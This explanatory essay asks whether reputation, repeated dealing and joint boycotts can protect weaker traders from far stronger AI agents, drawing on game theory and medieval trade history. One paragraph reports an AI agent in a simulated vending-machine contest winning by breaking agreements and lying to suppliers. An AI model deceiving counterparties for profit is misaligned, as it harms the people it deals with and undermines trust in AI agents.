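# Whether reputation and repeated dealing can protect people who trade with far stronger AI agents

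## What would it take for reputation to protect the weaker trader?

People often trade where no court would enforce their bargain, as medieval merchants did with agents overseas. Such trade depends mostly on the prospect of future trade. A partner who cheats loses the victim's future business, and other people's too if they hear about it. Economists have worked out when that prospect keeps a trader honest. The question now matters in practice because of AI agents, programs built on AI models that can negotiate, handle money and carry out work with little supervision. Some of them may come to have far more power and information than the people they deal with, and it isn't obvious that the threat of lost business would still protect those people.

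Suppose a shopkeeper wants a monthly report on which foreign suppliers are reliable. An AI agent offers each report for 70 dollars, paid in advance. An honest report is worth 90 dollars to the shopkeeper and costs the agent 60 dollars in data, computing time and fees to other services. The agent could instead make up a plausible report at almost no cost and keep nearly all of the 70 dollars.

Software for such a sale already exists. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, a protocol from May 2025 that lets programs pay for data and computation in digital currency, and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. Neither necessarily ties an agent to a verified principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and a court can do little if nobody can find the principal. Agents can move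 money through their wallets, but under existing US law they cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). This may change, as PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a plan for a new type of corporate entity designed for such agents. Until a framework like this exists, the shopkeeper has to rely on something other than the law.

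The shopkeeper's difficulty is also a problem for the agent. It would gain 10 dollars from an honest sale if she believed its promise, but everyone can see that once it has the money, it will profit from breaking its word. A shopkeeper who foresees this doesn't buy, and they lose a trade that would have made them 30 dollars better off in total. Economists call this a commitment problem. *The fundamental problem of exchange* (Greif, 2000) treats it as basic to trade in general, because people have to be able to commit to their side of an exchange as well as recognise that it would benefit them.

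There is some evidence that current AI agents break their word when it is profitable. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the safety company Andon Labs ran a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. The winner, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, made a record profit of 11,182 dollars while breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers. The broken agreements included price-fixing pacts with rivals, and customers are not harmed when such pacts collapse. The lies to suppliers are closer to the shopkeeper's case.

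Either repeated dealing or reputation might keep the agent honest without a court. In repeated dealing, the same two parties trade many times, so each can respond to cheating by refusing further trade. The shopkeeper needs only her own memory for this. A trader's reputation is what others believe about it from its past conduct, and they use it to decide how to deal with the trader. Reputation can work even if the shopkeeper buys only one report, provided she can learn how earlier buyers fared and later buyers will hear how she fared.

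Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes a slightly different distinction, between expecting a trader to do something and believing it to be a certain kind of trader. Buyers may expect honest reports because the agent would lose future sales if it faked one, or they may infer from its good record that the agent is honest. A year of sound reports is consistent with both explanations. But if the agent was honest only because future sales were worth more to it than faking a report, buyers can't use its record to predict what it will do once they no longer are.

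### When honesty pays

The agent's surplus from one honest sale, s, is 10 dollars here. The one-off gain, g, is how much more the agent gets by cheating once than by trading honestly that time, which here is the 60 dollars of costs it saves. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar gained one period later. Suppose the shopkeeper stops buying for good after a single fake.

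An agent that cheats gains g now. It loses next month's surplus, worth d × s today, and the following month's, worth d × d × s, and so on without end. Those losses add up to d × s / (1 − d), which is the value of future trade. Honesty pays if

d × s / (1 − d) ≥ g.

With the shopkeeper's numbers, 10d must be at least 60(1 − d), so d must be at least 60/70, or about 0.857. Cabral's model of a seller whose buyers cannot judge quality before they pay gives the same answer. If the price is 1 and good work costs e, the seller stays honest when d is greater than e.

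Even a patient agent can fall below the threshold of 0.857, because the discount factor also includes the chance that the dealings end for reasons other than cheating. Without that chance, the agent would stay honest unless it required more than about 17 per cent a month to wait for its money. But if it values next month's dollar at 95 cents, and there is a one in ten chance each month that its operator retires it or the shopkeeper closes, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the agent cheats.

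Suppose the shopkeeper recognises a fake only half the time. An agent that sells a fake then has only a 50% chance of losing the same future trade, so the left side of the condition halves, and d must be at least 0.923.

From the condition one can read off five things that reputation needs.

The one-off gain from cheating has to be limited. In this trade, the shopkeeper limits it by buying one report at a time; if she paid for a year in advance, g would be twelve times as large. The limit has to hold in every period, not just on average. In a lending model of Cabral's, a borrower whose returns vary is harder to trust than one who earns the same average return every time, because the temptation to run off with the loan is strongest in a bad period. Success can also increase the temptation. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good record attracts larger orders, which leave more for a cheat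 to take.

Future trade has to be worth something to the party that might cheat, however much it is worth to the victim. The shopkeeper may depend on her monthly report for her living, but her dependence doesn't give the agent a reason to be honest.

Somebody has to notice the cheating, preferably without mistaking honest failure for it. If one honest report in ten turns out badly through no fault of the agent, and the shopkeeper leaves for good after any bad report, even an honest agent risks losing her as a customer. The agent therefore gains less from honesty, and the threshold rises to 0.952 even though she catches every fake. Cabral's remedy is to stop buying for a while and then come back, which is enough to deter a patient seller from cheating and doesn't ruin an honest one.

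Noise still reduces the gains from cooperation. In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) considers two partners who could each earn 2 per period by making an effort, but who see only whether their joint result was good or bad. Suppose the result is good nine times in ten when both work and six times in ten when one shirks. If the two always act alike, each can average at most about 1.67, however patient they are, because deterring shirking means also punishing bad luck. The loss disappears if each partner's work produces a separate signal and whoever seems to have shirked pays the other a fine.

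The terms of the bargain also matter. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, treats loss of reputation as a substitute for legal liability, and notes that what counts as a breach depends on what the seller promised. A seller that promises a good product may lose its reputation over an accident, but one that promises a refund for a bad product loses it only by refusing to pay, which is much easier to see. Promising a refund helps least with work that normally fails, such as research, where the buyer can learn very little from a bad month. Much of the work people might hire an AI agent to do is like this.

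Reputation can protect the weaker trader only if the stronger agent has a lasting identity, since an agent that can easily drop a bad name and return under a new one has little to lose.

Other customers also have to join the punishment, at least where one customer's business is worth less than the gain from cheating. They can do this through a joint boycott, in which many traders agree not to deal with anyone who has cheated one of them. Suppose the agent serves twenty shopkeepers like this one, and all of them leave if it cheats any of them. Cheating one shopkeeper for 60 dollars then puts 200 dollars a month at risk, so a discount factor of 0.231 is enough to deter it. But if the agent cheats all twenty in the same month, it gains 1,200 dollars, and the threshold returns to 0.857. A joint boycott therefore adds protection against an agent that cheats customers one at a time, but not against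 one that can cheat them all at once.

### Four ways of being stronger

An AI can be "far stronger" in several ways, and each affects the condition differently. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates an AI's independence from people, its bargaining power and the harm each side can do to the other. Capability itself doesn't affect Mohseni's condition for when people can benefit from trading with an AI that doesn't care about them. A more capable AI gains more from cooperating, but it could also produce more alone, and the two effects cancel. The outcome depends on which advantages come with the capability. The following applies Mohseni's three advantages, plus information, to the shopkeeper's trade.

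| The agent's advantage | What changes in the condition | Discount factor needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original trade) | s = 10, g = 60 | 0.857 |
| Force | It can empty her 5,000-dollar account, so g = 5,000 | 0.998 |
| Information | She recognises only one fake in ten | 0.984 |
| Ability to do without her | It could earn 8 a month elsewhere with the same resources, so losing her costs it only 2 | 0.968 |
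| Bargaining power | It gets the price up to 88, so s = 28 | 0.682 |

Force can do more damage than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that a wronged customer can stop buying. If the agent can force her to keep paying, it loses no business by wronging her, and the left side of the condition is zero.

If an agent can do without the weaker trader, she can still refuse to deal with it, but her refusal does it no harm. She loses her leverage, meaning her ability to withhold something the agent needs or to harm it in some other way. This is a separate matter from how capable the agent is, since an immensely capable agent may still need her custom, and one no cleverer than she is may have a thousand other buyers.

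Unlike the agent's other advantages, bargaining power makes cheating less tempting. An agent that earns 28 dollars a month from the shopkeeper has more to lose than one that earns 10, so she can rely on it more. But for the agent to earn 28 dollars, she has to pay 88 dollars for something worth 90 to her. As the agent's profit from honest trade rises, she becomes safer from fraud but gains less from the trade.

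### Protection from what?

The condition does not determine the price, even when it holds by a wide margin and the agent never sends a fake. With a discount factor of 0.95, any price from about $63 up to $90 can last indefinitely. At $89, the agent delivers faithfully every month because the business is worth keeping, and the shopkeeper pays because she still gains a dollar and expects the agent to refuse anything lower. At $64, she gets nearly all the gain. Each of these arrangements is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone.

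Game Theory 101's *The Folk Theorem* says that repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, and Wolitzky gives the standard account of their range. If players are patient enough and can observe enough about each other's conduct, almost any feasible division of the gains can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Some of those divisions give the stronger side nearly everything. Wolitzky notes that analysts sometimes assume players will settle on a cooperative equilibrium where one exists. A good deal of optimism about repeated trade relies on that assumption, but even a cooperative equilibrium may give one side most of the gains.

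*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates how terms can be lopsided without anyone cheating. In December 2025, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned either the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and for 38 when Haiku did. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the middle. These were colleagues trading cheap goods, and the gap was between two AI models rather than between an AI and a person. Still, nobody had committed an offence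 that other traders could punish with a boycott.

A weaker trader may want protection from cheating, seizure and bad terms. Cheating happens within a deal, as when the agent takes the 70 dollars and invents the report. Seizure means taking things that were never part of any deal, such as the money in the shopkeeper's account. Bad terms leave the trader worse off even though the agent keeps every promise. The basic condition covers cheating directly. It covers seizure only if g is much larger and she is still free to refuse trade afterwards. For seizure, g must be larger because she can limit the size of her orders more easily than the size of her possessions. The condition does not protect her against bad terms.

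Whether a party is worse off can be judged against two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is how well off it would be if the other party did not exist, and the disagreement point is how well off it would be if bargaining failed. For the shopkeeper as described so far, the two are the same, because she goes without the report if she and the agent can't agree. If they split the 30 dollars of gains equally, she pays 75 dollars.

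Now suppose the agent can flood her shop with false orders, at no cost to itself, whenever she declines to buy, and that each month of this costs her 40 dollars. Her no-interaction baseline is unchanged, but her disagreement point is now 40 dollars below it. If they split the gains equally from there, the price is 95 dollars. She accepts because losing 5 dollars a month is better than losing 40. The agent sends a sound report every time and has more reason than before to keep her as a customer. Although the relationship passes every test of honest dealing, she is 5 dollars a month worse off than if the agent had never existed.

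Mohseni's case about humanity as a whole rests on the gap between what people had before AI and what they would have if bargaining with AI failed. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. An agreement between people and AI could therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both and still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni uses the world before AI as the benchmark because it is implied by the hope that people will gain from the relationship, and doesn't claim that it is the right standard of fairness. The gap is zero if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, because people then lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials lowers what they would be left with if bargaining failed, even if it uses no violence and pays the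 market price for everything it takes.

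## How did medieval merchants trust distant agents without a common court?

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa who sold pepper and other goods across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, from Spain and Sicily to Egypt and the Levant. A merchant could be in only one port at a time, so he sent goods to agents elsewhere, who took delivery, paid the port officials, found buyers and sent back the money. He could not watch them do any of this. His return depended on local prices, damage at sea, theft and bribes, so an agent could keep some of the money and blame any of these for the shortfall.

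The law did not help much. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, cites a case from 1095 in which an agent received 70 dinars and reported losing all but 20. The merchant was certain the agent had cheated him but could not sue, because Jewish law did not make an agent liable for even a terrible result. The missing 50 dinars would have covered a middle-class family's spending for a year and a half to two years. Early in the twelfth century, two brokers, a father and son, vanished from Fustat, now part of Cairo, with about 200 dinars' worth of other people's goods.

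Most of what historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a Fustat synagogue. People left papers there because the writing might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 of these documents that concern known traders. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 55 accounts and 26 court documents among them, and most of the rest are letters between merchants and agents.

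### The coalition

Greif argues that the Maghribi traders formed what he calls a coalition. They wrote to each other constantly about how agents behaved as well as about business, so a merchant could learn something about an agent before hiring him and check on him afterwards. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, sets out the unwritten contract that Greif believes they followed. Members hired only other members as agents, and paid them more than they could earn elsewhere. No member would hire an agent who had cheated any other member. A cheat also lost protection for his own goods, because an agent could cheat him without being treated as a cheat. This last rule helped deter cheating because a Maghribi trader usually worked as both a merchant and an agent, so a cheat was likely to have goods of his own in other members' hands.

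In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) used a formal model of the coalition to explain why merchants can keep an agent honest with a lower wage if they would all boycott him for cheating than if only the merchant he cheated would punish him. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning.

Suppose an agent handles goods that he could run off with for 100 dinars. If he is honest he earns a wage w each season. One season in ten the job ends through no fault of his, perhaps because the merchant goes bankrupt. An agent with a clean name and no job has an even chance of finding one each season, and earns nothing until he does. His discount factor is 0.9. Let E be what his job is worth to him if he stays honest, counting all his later earnings, and let U be what his prospects are worth when he starts a season with a clean name but no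 job. Then

E = w + 0.9 × (0.9E + 0.1U)

U = 0.5E + 0.5 × 0.9U

which gives U = 0.909E and E = 9.24w.

If nobody will hire a cheat again, cheating brings the agent 100 dinars and nothing after that. He stays honest as long as E is at least 100, which takes a wage of 10.8 dinars. If only the merchant he cheated refuses to rehire him, he keeps the 100 dinars and can look for work next season like anyone else. Cheating is then worth 100 + 0.9U, or 100 + 0.818E. To keep him honest, E must be at least 550, which takes a wage of 59.5 dinars. A merchant who expects to make 40 dinars before paying his agent can afford the first wage but not the second, so he ships his goods only if the other merchants also refuse to hire cheats.

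Punishment by a single merchant works even less well when jobs are easy to find, because an agent fired for cheating can soon find work with an employer who hasn't heard about it. If an agent out of work finds a new job nine times in ten, a merchant acting alone has to pay 92 dinars to keep him honest, while the wage needed under a joint boycott falls slightly, to about 10.

Greif argues that even a merchant who lost nothing to a cheat has reason to turn him away, because a cheat has less to lose than other agents and is therefore more expensive to keep honest. In the example, a cheat whom nobody else will hire has no prospects once his present job ends, so the job is worth only w + 0.81E to him. Keeping him honest takes a wage of 19 dinars, compared with 10.8 for an agent with a clean record. A merchant saves about 8 dinars by hiring someone else, so he has reason to join the boycott even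 if he lacks public spirit and doesn't believe the cheat is dishonest by nature.

A merchant has reason to avoid a known cheat only if he expects other merchants to avoid the cheat too. If he thinks they will keep hiring the cheat, then the cheat has as much future business to lose as any other agent, and there is no reason to avoid him. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected other merchants to stay away, while the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa expected only those close to the victim to react, and relied more on courts and on repeated dealing.

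The wage is the weakest part of this account. As Bernstein points out, two Maghribi traders would usually look after each other's goods, exchanging services of roughly equal value, instead of one employing the other for a wage. Greif suggested to Bernstein that merchants might have given their agents unusually good service in place of extra wages, but the agents would then have owed better service in return. Harbord shows in a 2006 model how such "formal friendships" could have supported unpaid agency. An agent may then have stayed honest because he would otherwise lose help with his own goods, which he needed as much as the other merchants needed his help.

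### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the coalition existed. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows one, and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents abroad. They accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. The dispute depends largely on how to read a handful of letters.

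One of these is about Khallūf ben Mūsā, an agent in Palermo. Around 1051 he sold another merchant's pepper at a low price for fear of arousing suspicion. He later got more for his own pepper, and shared the gain with the other merchant although no law required it. Greif notes that Khallūf was planning to do less business with this man. If so, concern for what other traders would hear explains the gift better than repeated dealing between the two does. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without trouble, which is also possible.

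Another letter comes from Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie think he was accused in a court of law, but Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, meant any place where people gathered. In either case, people with no part in the quarrel avoided Abūn. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, he cleared his name but still had little success in keeping up his connections. His example would have frightened honest traders as well as those thinking of cheating.

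In the third case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat said that his agent in Tunisia, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, had failed to send him the proceeds of a sale. The merchant went to court several times without success, then threatened to make the agent's conduct known to Jewish communities in east and west. In Tunisia, people who owed Yaḥyā money began holding it back. Edwards and Ogilvie see this as a legal system enforcing an agency agreement. Greif thinks the community could hurt the agent even though the court couldn't make him pay. The merchant evidently thought a court was worth using, if only to make the accusation public.

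The two sides have moved closer on the role of courts than their tone suggests. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics in 2008 called the legal system the Maghribis' main means of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to say how much it mattered compared with other means. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, settled debts and accounts, and publicized misconduct. He denies that they could do much about a dishonest agent overseas, and says that the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and no actual dispute in a Muslim one. His critics answer that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to measure the use of courts. If so, the papers don't support frequent use of courts either.

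A more serious objection to the coalition explanation is Goldberg's conclusion, reported by Bernstein, that no evidence shows the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to. Greif has replied that a complete boycott wasn't necessary, and the earlier example supports him. Suppose a cheat has one chance in ten each season of finding a merchant who hasn't heard about him, and cheats again whenever he does. The wage that deters cheating then rises from 10.8 dinars to about 21, still only around a third of what a merchant would have to pay if he alone punished cheating.

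Bernstein's own study, based on over 200 of the letters, examines how news could have travelled without a closed group. The traders in each port knew one another well, and a smaller number of ties connected the ports. Network theorists call this a small world, because a message can get from almost anyone to almost anyone else in a few steps. A merchant didn't have to follow everybody's conduct all the time, because he could ask someone in the right port. Bernstein concludes that reputation could have supported the trade with little help from courts, and without formal membership or any power to expel. The letters are better evidence of the connections than of what news passed along them. Historians object that they contain too little of the information about conduct that such a system would need, and Bernstein presents the network as a way trade might have worked. It is reasonable to believe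 that a Maghribi agent had a reputation to lose and knew it, but nobody has shown that this would have been enough without any courts.

### Judges who kept records

Letters between acquaintances become less useful as a market grows and fills with strangers. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, studied how merchants might have handled this at the Champagne fairs, the center of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns east of Paris. Merchants often sold from samples and promised to deliver the rest later, and a merchant who had gone home could break his promise with little fear of arrest.

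In the model, two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, the prospect of punishment by their next partner could keep traders honest, even if no two of them ever met twice. If nobody knew anything about a partner's past, they would all cheat. Keeping a large community fully informed would be very expensive, so the model includes a judge who supplies only the information each trader needs.

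Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. They trade only if both have asked and both records are clean. A trader whose partner then cheats can complain, at his own expense, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but if he refuses, the judge permanently records the refusal, and anyone who asks about him later will decline to trade.

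Since the system can't force anyone to comply, each step has to be worthwhile for the person who takes it. Asking about a partner's record has to cost less than the profit on one honest trade. Traders might still skip the fee and rely on others to check, so only those who asked beforehand can complain. The damages have to cover at least the cost of complaining, or victims won't complain and the cheat will keep his clean record.

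The damages must also cost the cheat at least as much as he gained, but not so much that he would rather give up the fairs. With a fee of Q for asking and a discount factor of d, this means

(1 − Q) × d / (1 − d) ≥ cost of paying the damages ≥ one-off gain from cheating.

The left side is the value of future trade, as in the basic condition for the shopkeeper's agent, with the fee subtracted from each trade's profit.

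The system can tolerate surprisingly high costs. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, a cheat earns 7 where an honest trader earns 1, so cheating gains him 6. Asking about a trading partner costs a third of the profit on an honest trade, and complaining costs 3. Half of whatever a cheat hands over is lost, as might happen if he had to sell land in a hurry. With a discount factor of 0.9, his future trade is worth nine times the two-thirds he keeps from each trade after asking, which is also 6. He can therefore be made to pay at most 6, of which 3 reaches the victim, just enough to cover the complaint.

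The victim in this example recovers the cost of complaining but none of what the cheat took, so the system protects him only by making cheating unprofitable. The judge can't deter a theft worth more than all the thief's later trade, because the thief would give up that trade rather than pay damages that outweighed his gain.

All this assumes an honest judge. A dishonest one could demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may still refuse if he expects that paying once will bring further demands, and the judge then loses his fee and gets no bribe. But this works only if the gain from cheating is somewhat smaller than it could be with an honest judge. With the numbers above, bribing the judge and cheating becomes the better plan once cheating earns more than about 6.3, so the example with 7 fails.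 They think it is harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real judgment, because he and the cheat can share the proceeds.

### Public courts at the fairs

The model doesn't describe how the fairs were run. Milgrom and colleagues call it a stylization, though they believe many of its features match practice there, and they contrast it with enforcement by a state. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reviewed the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and found public courts nearly everywhere. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed special wardens for the fairs, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the merchants' cases, and one priory's court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction.

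This is strong evidence against using the fairs as an example of trade without a state, though it doesn't show that reputation was unimportant. In 1242–3, when men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims were compensated. His courts had no power in Italy, but Piacenza's merchants wanted to keep trading at his fairs. He was threatening a joint boycott, which he could enforce by turning merchants away from the fairs, without having to persuade each of the other merchants to take part.

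Relying on a ruler is also risky. Ogilvie argues in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished because rulers protected everyone who came, and that trade went elsewhere because rulers began to reserve their help for privileged groups. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 by 1298–9.

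### What the traders had in common

Whatever the mix of courts and reputation, both worked among people of roughly similar power. A Maghribi merchant who depended on an agent in Palermo might also be looking after that agent's goods in Fustat. In the model of the fairs, the two traders have the same choices and the same possible gains and losses. At the real fairs, the counts helped keep merchants on equal terms by refusing to give local merchants privileges over foreign ones.

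The traders also understood each other's business. An agent might lie about the price of pepper, but other merchants in the port sold pepper too and could judge whether his report was plausible. They knew enough to become suspicious, though they could not always prove that he had lied, as the merchant with the missing 50 dinars discovered.

A bad reputation was hard to escape because traders knew one another's families and home towns. Yaḥyā ben Mūsā had to answer for his dead father's debts as well as his own conduct. When Abūn tried to recover his standing, he added his North African birthplace to his signature, presumably because he valued his connection with the group.

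The merchants also needed one another. "People cannot operate without people," one of the Maghribis wrote, and a trader without associates could sell only where he was. Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries to the Champagne fairs and bought cloth and wool from the Flemish and French, who had come for the spices. Each side would have lost a large part of its business if the other had stayed at home.

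## What stopped rulers from seizing foreign merchants' goods?

A merchant who took his goods abroad also had to deal with the ruler of the port, who was far more powerful and had soldiers and a jail. The ruler could seize goods the merchant stored inside his walls, or do nothing while his subjects took them. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, describes a riot in Boston, England, in or just before 1241. After a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put six of them in the stocks, beat the rest, and carried off their silver cups, money and goods.

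Rulers knew that they lost trade when merchants' goods were unsafe. Edward I of England observed in 1283 that many merchants stayed away because his kingdom did not protect their property well. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, and more than doubled after the local ruler agreed in 1161 to protect Genoese goods. But a ruler's promise was hard to believe because of the commitment problem. He gained by promising safety before the merchants came and by robbing them afterwards.

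In 1994, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast published a model of how merchants could hold such a ruler to his word. In this model, unlike the earlier ones, the ruler has all the local force.

### A ruler and ten merchants

The model has a ruler and many identical merchants. Each year every merchant decides whether to bring goods to the ruler's city, and the ruler decides which of the visitors to protect. If x merchants come, their trade is worth f(x) in total, which rises with the number of merchants until it peaks at the full volume of trade. The ruler takes a share t of this value in tax and spends a share c on protection, so an honest ruler, who protects every visitor, earns (t − c) × f(x) a year. The merchants he protects divide what remains after tax and their own costs. If he leaves some of them unprotected, he saves the cost of protecting them, while they pay the tax and earn nothing. Greif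 notes that this saving can also stand for what a ruler gains by confiscating goods. The merchants can punish the ruler only by staying away.

Suppose ten merchants, each with cargo worth 40, together bring a ruler 60 a year. If one stops coming, the others fill most of the gap, and the ruler loses only 2 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a yearly loss starting next year has a present value of nine times the yearly amount, so losing one merchant costs the ruler 18. Suppose also that each further departure costs him at least as much as the one before, because fewer merchants are left to fill the gaps.

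| Merchants trading | Ruler's revenue a year | Yearly loss if one leaves | Value of that loss today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 18 |
| 9 | 58 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | 56 | 3 | 27 |
| 7 | 53 | 4 | 36 |
| 6 | 49 | 5 | 45 |
| 5 | 44 | 6 | 54 |

If each merchant acts alone, only the victim stays away after a robbery. Robbing one of the ten brings the ruler 40 and costs him 18, so he does it. The average merchant brings in 6 a year, worth 54 today, but the ruler loses less than that when a single merchant leaves. At the full volume of trade in the model, one merchant more or fewer doesn't change the total, so the ruler loses nothing by driving a few away, however much he cares about the future.

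Sharing news helps merchants a little, even if they don't organise a response. When the victim's partner hears of the robbery and stays away too, the ruler loses 4 a year, or 36 in all, which is still less than 40. With only ten merchants, the loss would exceed 40 if a second friend also stayed away. But each merchant in the model is a tiny part of the trade, so if every victim can warn only a fixed number of others, the ruler loses almost nothing when they all stay away, however large that number is.

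Now suppose the merchants belong to a guild, an organisation that can order all ten of them to stay away. Robbing anyone then costs the ruler his whole revenue of 60 a year, worth 540 today. Even robbing all ten at once would bring him only 400, so he leaves them alone. In the model, honesty pays under a complete boycott if

(t − c) × d / (1 − d) ≥ c.

This is the same condition as for the shopkeeper's agent, applied to an average merchant, with the saved cost of protection as the one-off gain. The condition does not depend on the number of merchants. If each cargo were worth more than 54, or if the discount factor fell below about 0.87, the ruler would rob all ten merchants and give up their trade.

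### Why a merchant would break the boycott

Most of the merchants in a boycott have lost nothing to the ruler and would like to keep trading. In one version of the model, they stay away because they expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes during a boycott. Greif finds this implausible, since a ruler desperate for trade has good reason to treat the few who come fairly.

In the example, once only six merchants are trading, losing one of them costs the ruler 45, which is more than a cargo is worth. The six therefore have good reason to trust him even without a guild, so robbing some merchants has made him more trustworthy to the rest. He can also afford to offer them a discount, because each now brings him about 8 a year instead of 6. If six merchants break the boycott, he still earns 49 a year, and the boycott costs him only 99 in all, which is enough to deter him from robbing one or two merchants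 but not three.

Powerful rulers may have let foreign merchants organise, hold their own courts and elect their own consuls because they earned more by doing so. In the same example, only six merchants can safely come without a guild, and the ruler earns 49 a year. With a guild strong enough to punish him, all ten come and he earns 60.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) show in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the model's conclusion that merchants acting alone are too weak to deter a ruler depends on what the ruler gains by cheating. If neglecting a merchant saves the ruler only the small extra cost of protecting the last bit of trade, the merchant's refusal to return can be enough to deter him. But if the ruler gains the goods themselves, they find that the original conclusion holds, so merchants needed a guild more against seizure than against neglect.

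### How the boycotts went

The Hansa, an association of German trading towns that eventually had about 200 members, organized many of the best-known boycotts. It kept offices abroad, including one in Bruges, the main trading city of Flanders. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) traces the Hansa's boycotts over two centuries, and Greif covers the earlier ones and those of other merchants.

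| Date | Target | Grievance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1050 | Sicily | The ruler charged Maghribi traders a duty of 10 per cent instead of 5 | They sent their goods to Tunisia, and he dropped the extra duty after a year |
| 1280–82 | Bruges | Abuse of foreign merchants | Most foreign merchants moved to nearby Aardenburg; Bruges made a new agreement but ignored it for the Germans |
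| 1284 | Norway | An attack on a German ship | The German towns cut off grain, and Norway made amends after a famine; Bremen refused to take part |
| 1307–09 | Bruges | Breach of the earlier agreement | The Germans left without the other foreigners, and Bruges gave way |
| 1340–44 | Tabriz, in Persia | The ruler seized Genoese goods | He promised compensation and the Genoese returned, only to suffer robbery and killings |
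| 1358–60 | Flanders | Bruges would not pay for German losses in a war | Bruges offered privileges to Kampen, which accepted, and Cologne, which refused; Bruges then settled |
| 1388–92 | Flanders | Bruges had seized German goods in 1378 | The Prussian towns kept trading, but Bruges paid 11,100 Flemish pounds |
| 1435–36 | England | A dispute over trading rights | Cologne and others ignored the boycott, and the Hansa softened its claims |
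| 1451 | Flanders | A quarrel with Bruges | Cologne openly kept trading, and the Hansa narrowed the boycott |

Boycotts clearly could change a ruler's behavior. They worked best when the target could not easily replace what it lost, as with Norway's grain imports. The Hansa's later boycotts were weaker because its members wanted different things. The Prussian towns, for example, had no direct stake in the quarrel of 1388 and won special concessions to keep trading during it.

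Tabriz is the worst case for the theory. The boycott made the ruler agree to terms, but his promise proved unreliable, and the Genoese lost goods worth 200,000 lire. Italian merchants later turned down an invitation from another ruler of the city because he couldn't give them the guarantees they wanted. By then the threat of withdrawing their trade no longer protected them, so they could only stay away.

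Merchants also had to leave a city before they could boycott it. In 1377–78 the Hansa's office in Bruges told the German merchants to leave. The authorities heard of the order, arrested the merchants and took their goods, and the office had to back down. The merchants got compensation only through the boycott of 1388.

### Keeping members in line

Guilds policed their boycotts and severely punished members who broke them. In 1284 the German towns posted ships in the Danish straits to stop food from reaching Norway. Anyone who broke the Hansa's embargo on Novgorod, in Russia, faced death and the loss of his goods. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied a guild decision could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, or ship his wool with theirs. Anyone who ignored this ban faced a fine of 5 shillings, which gave members a reason to shun him.

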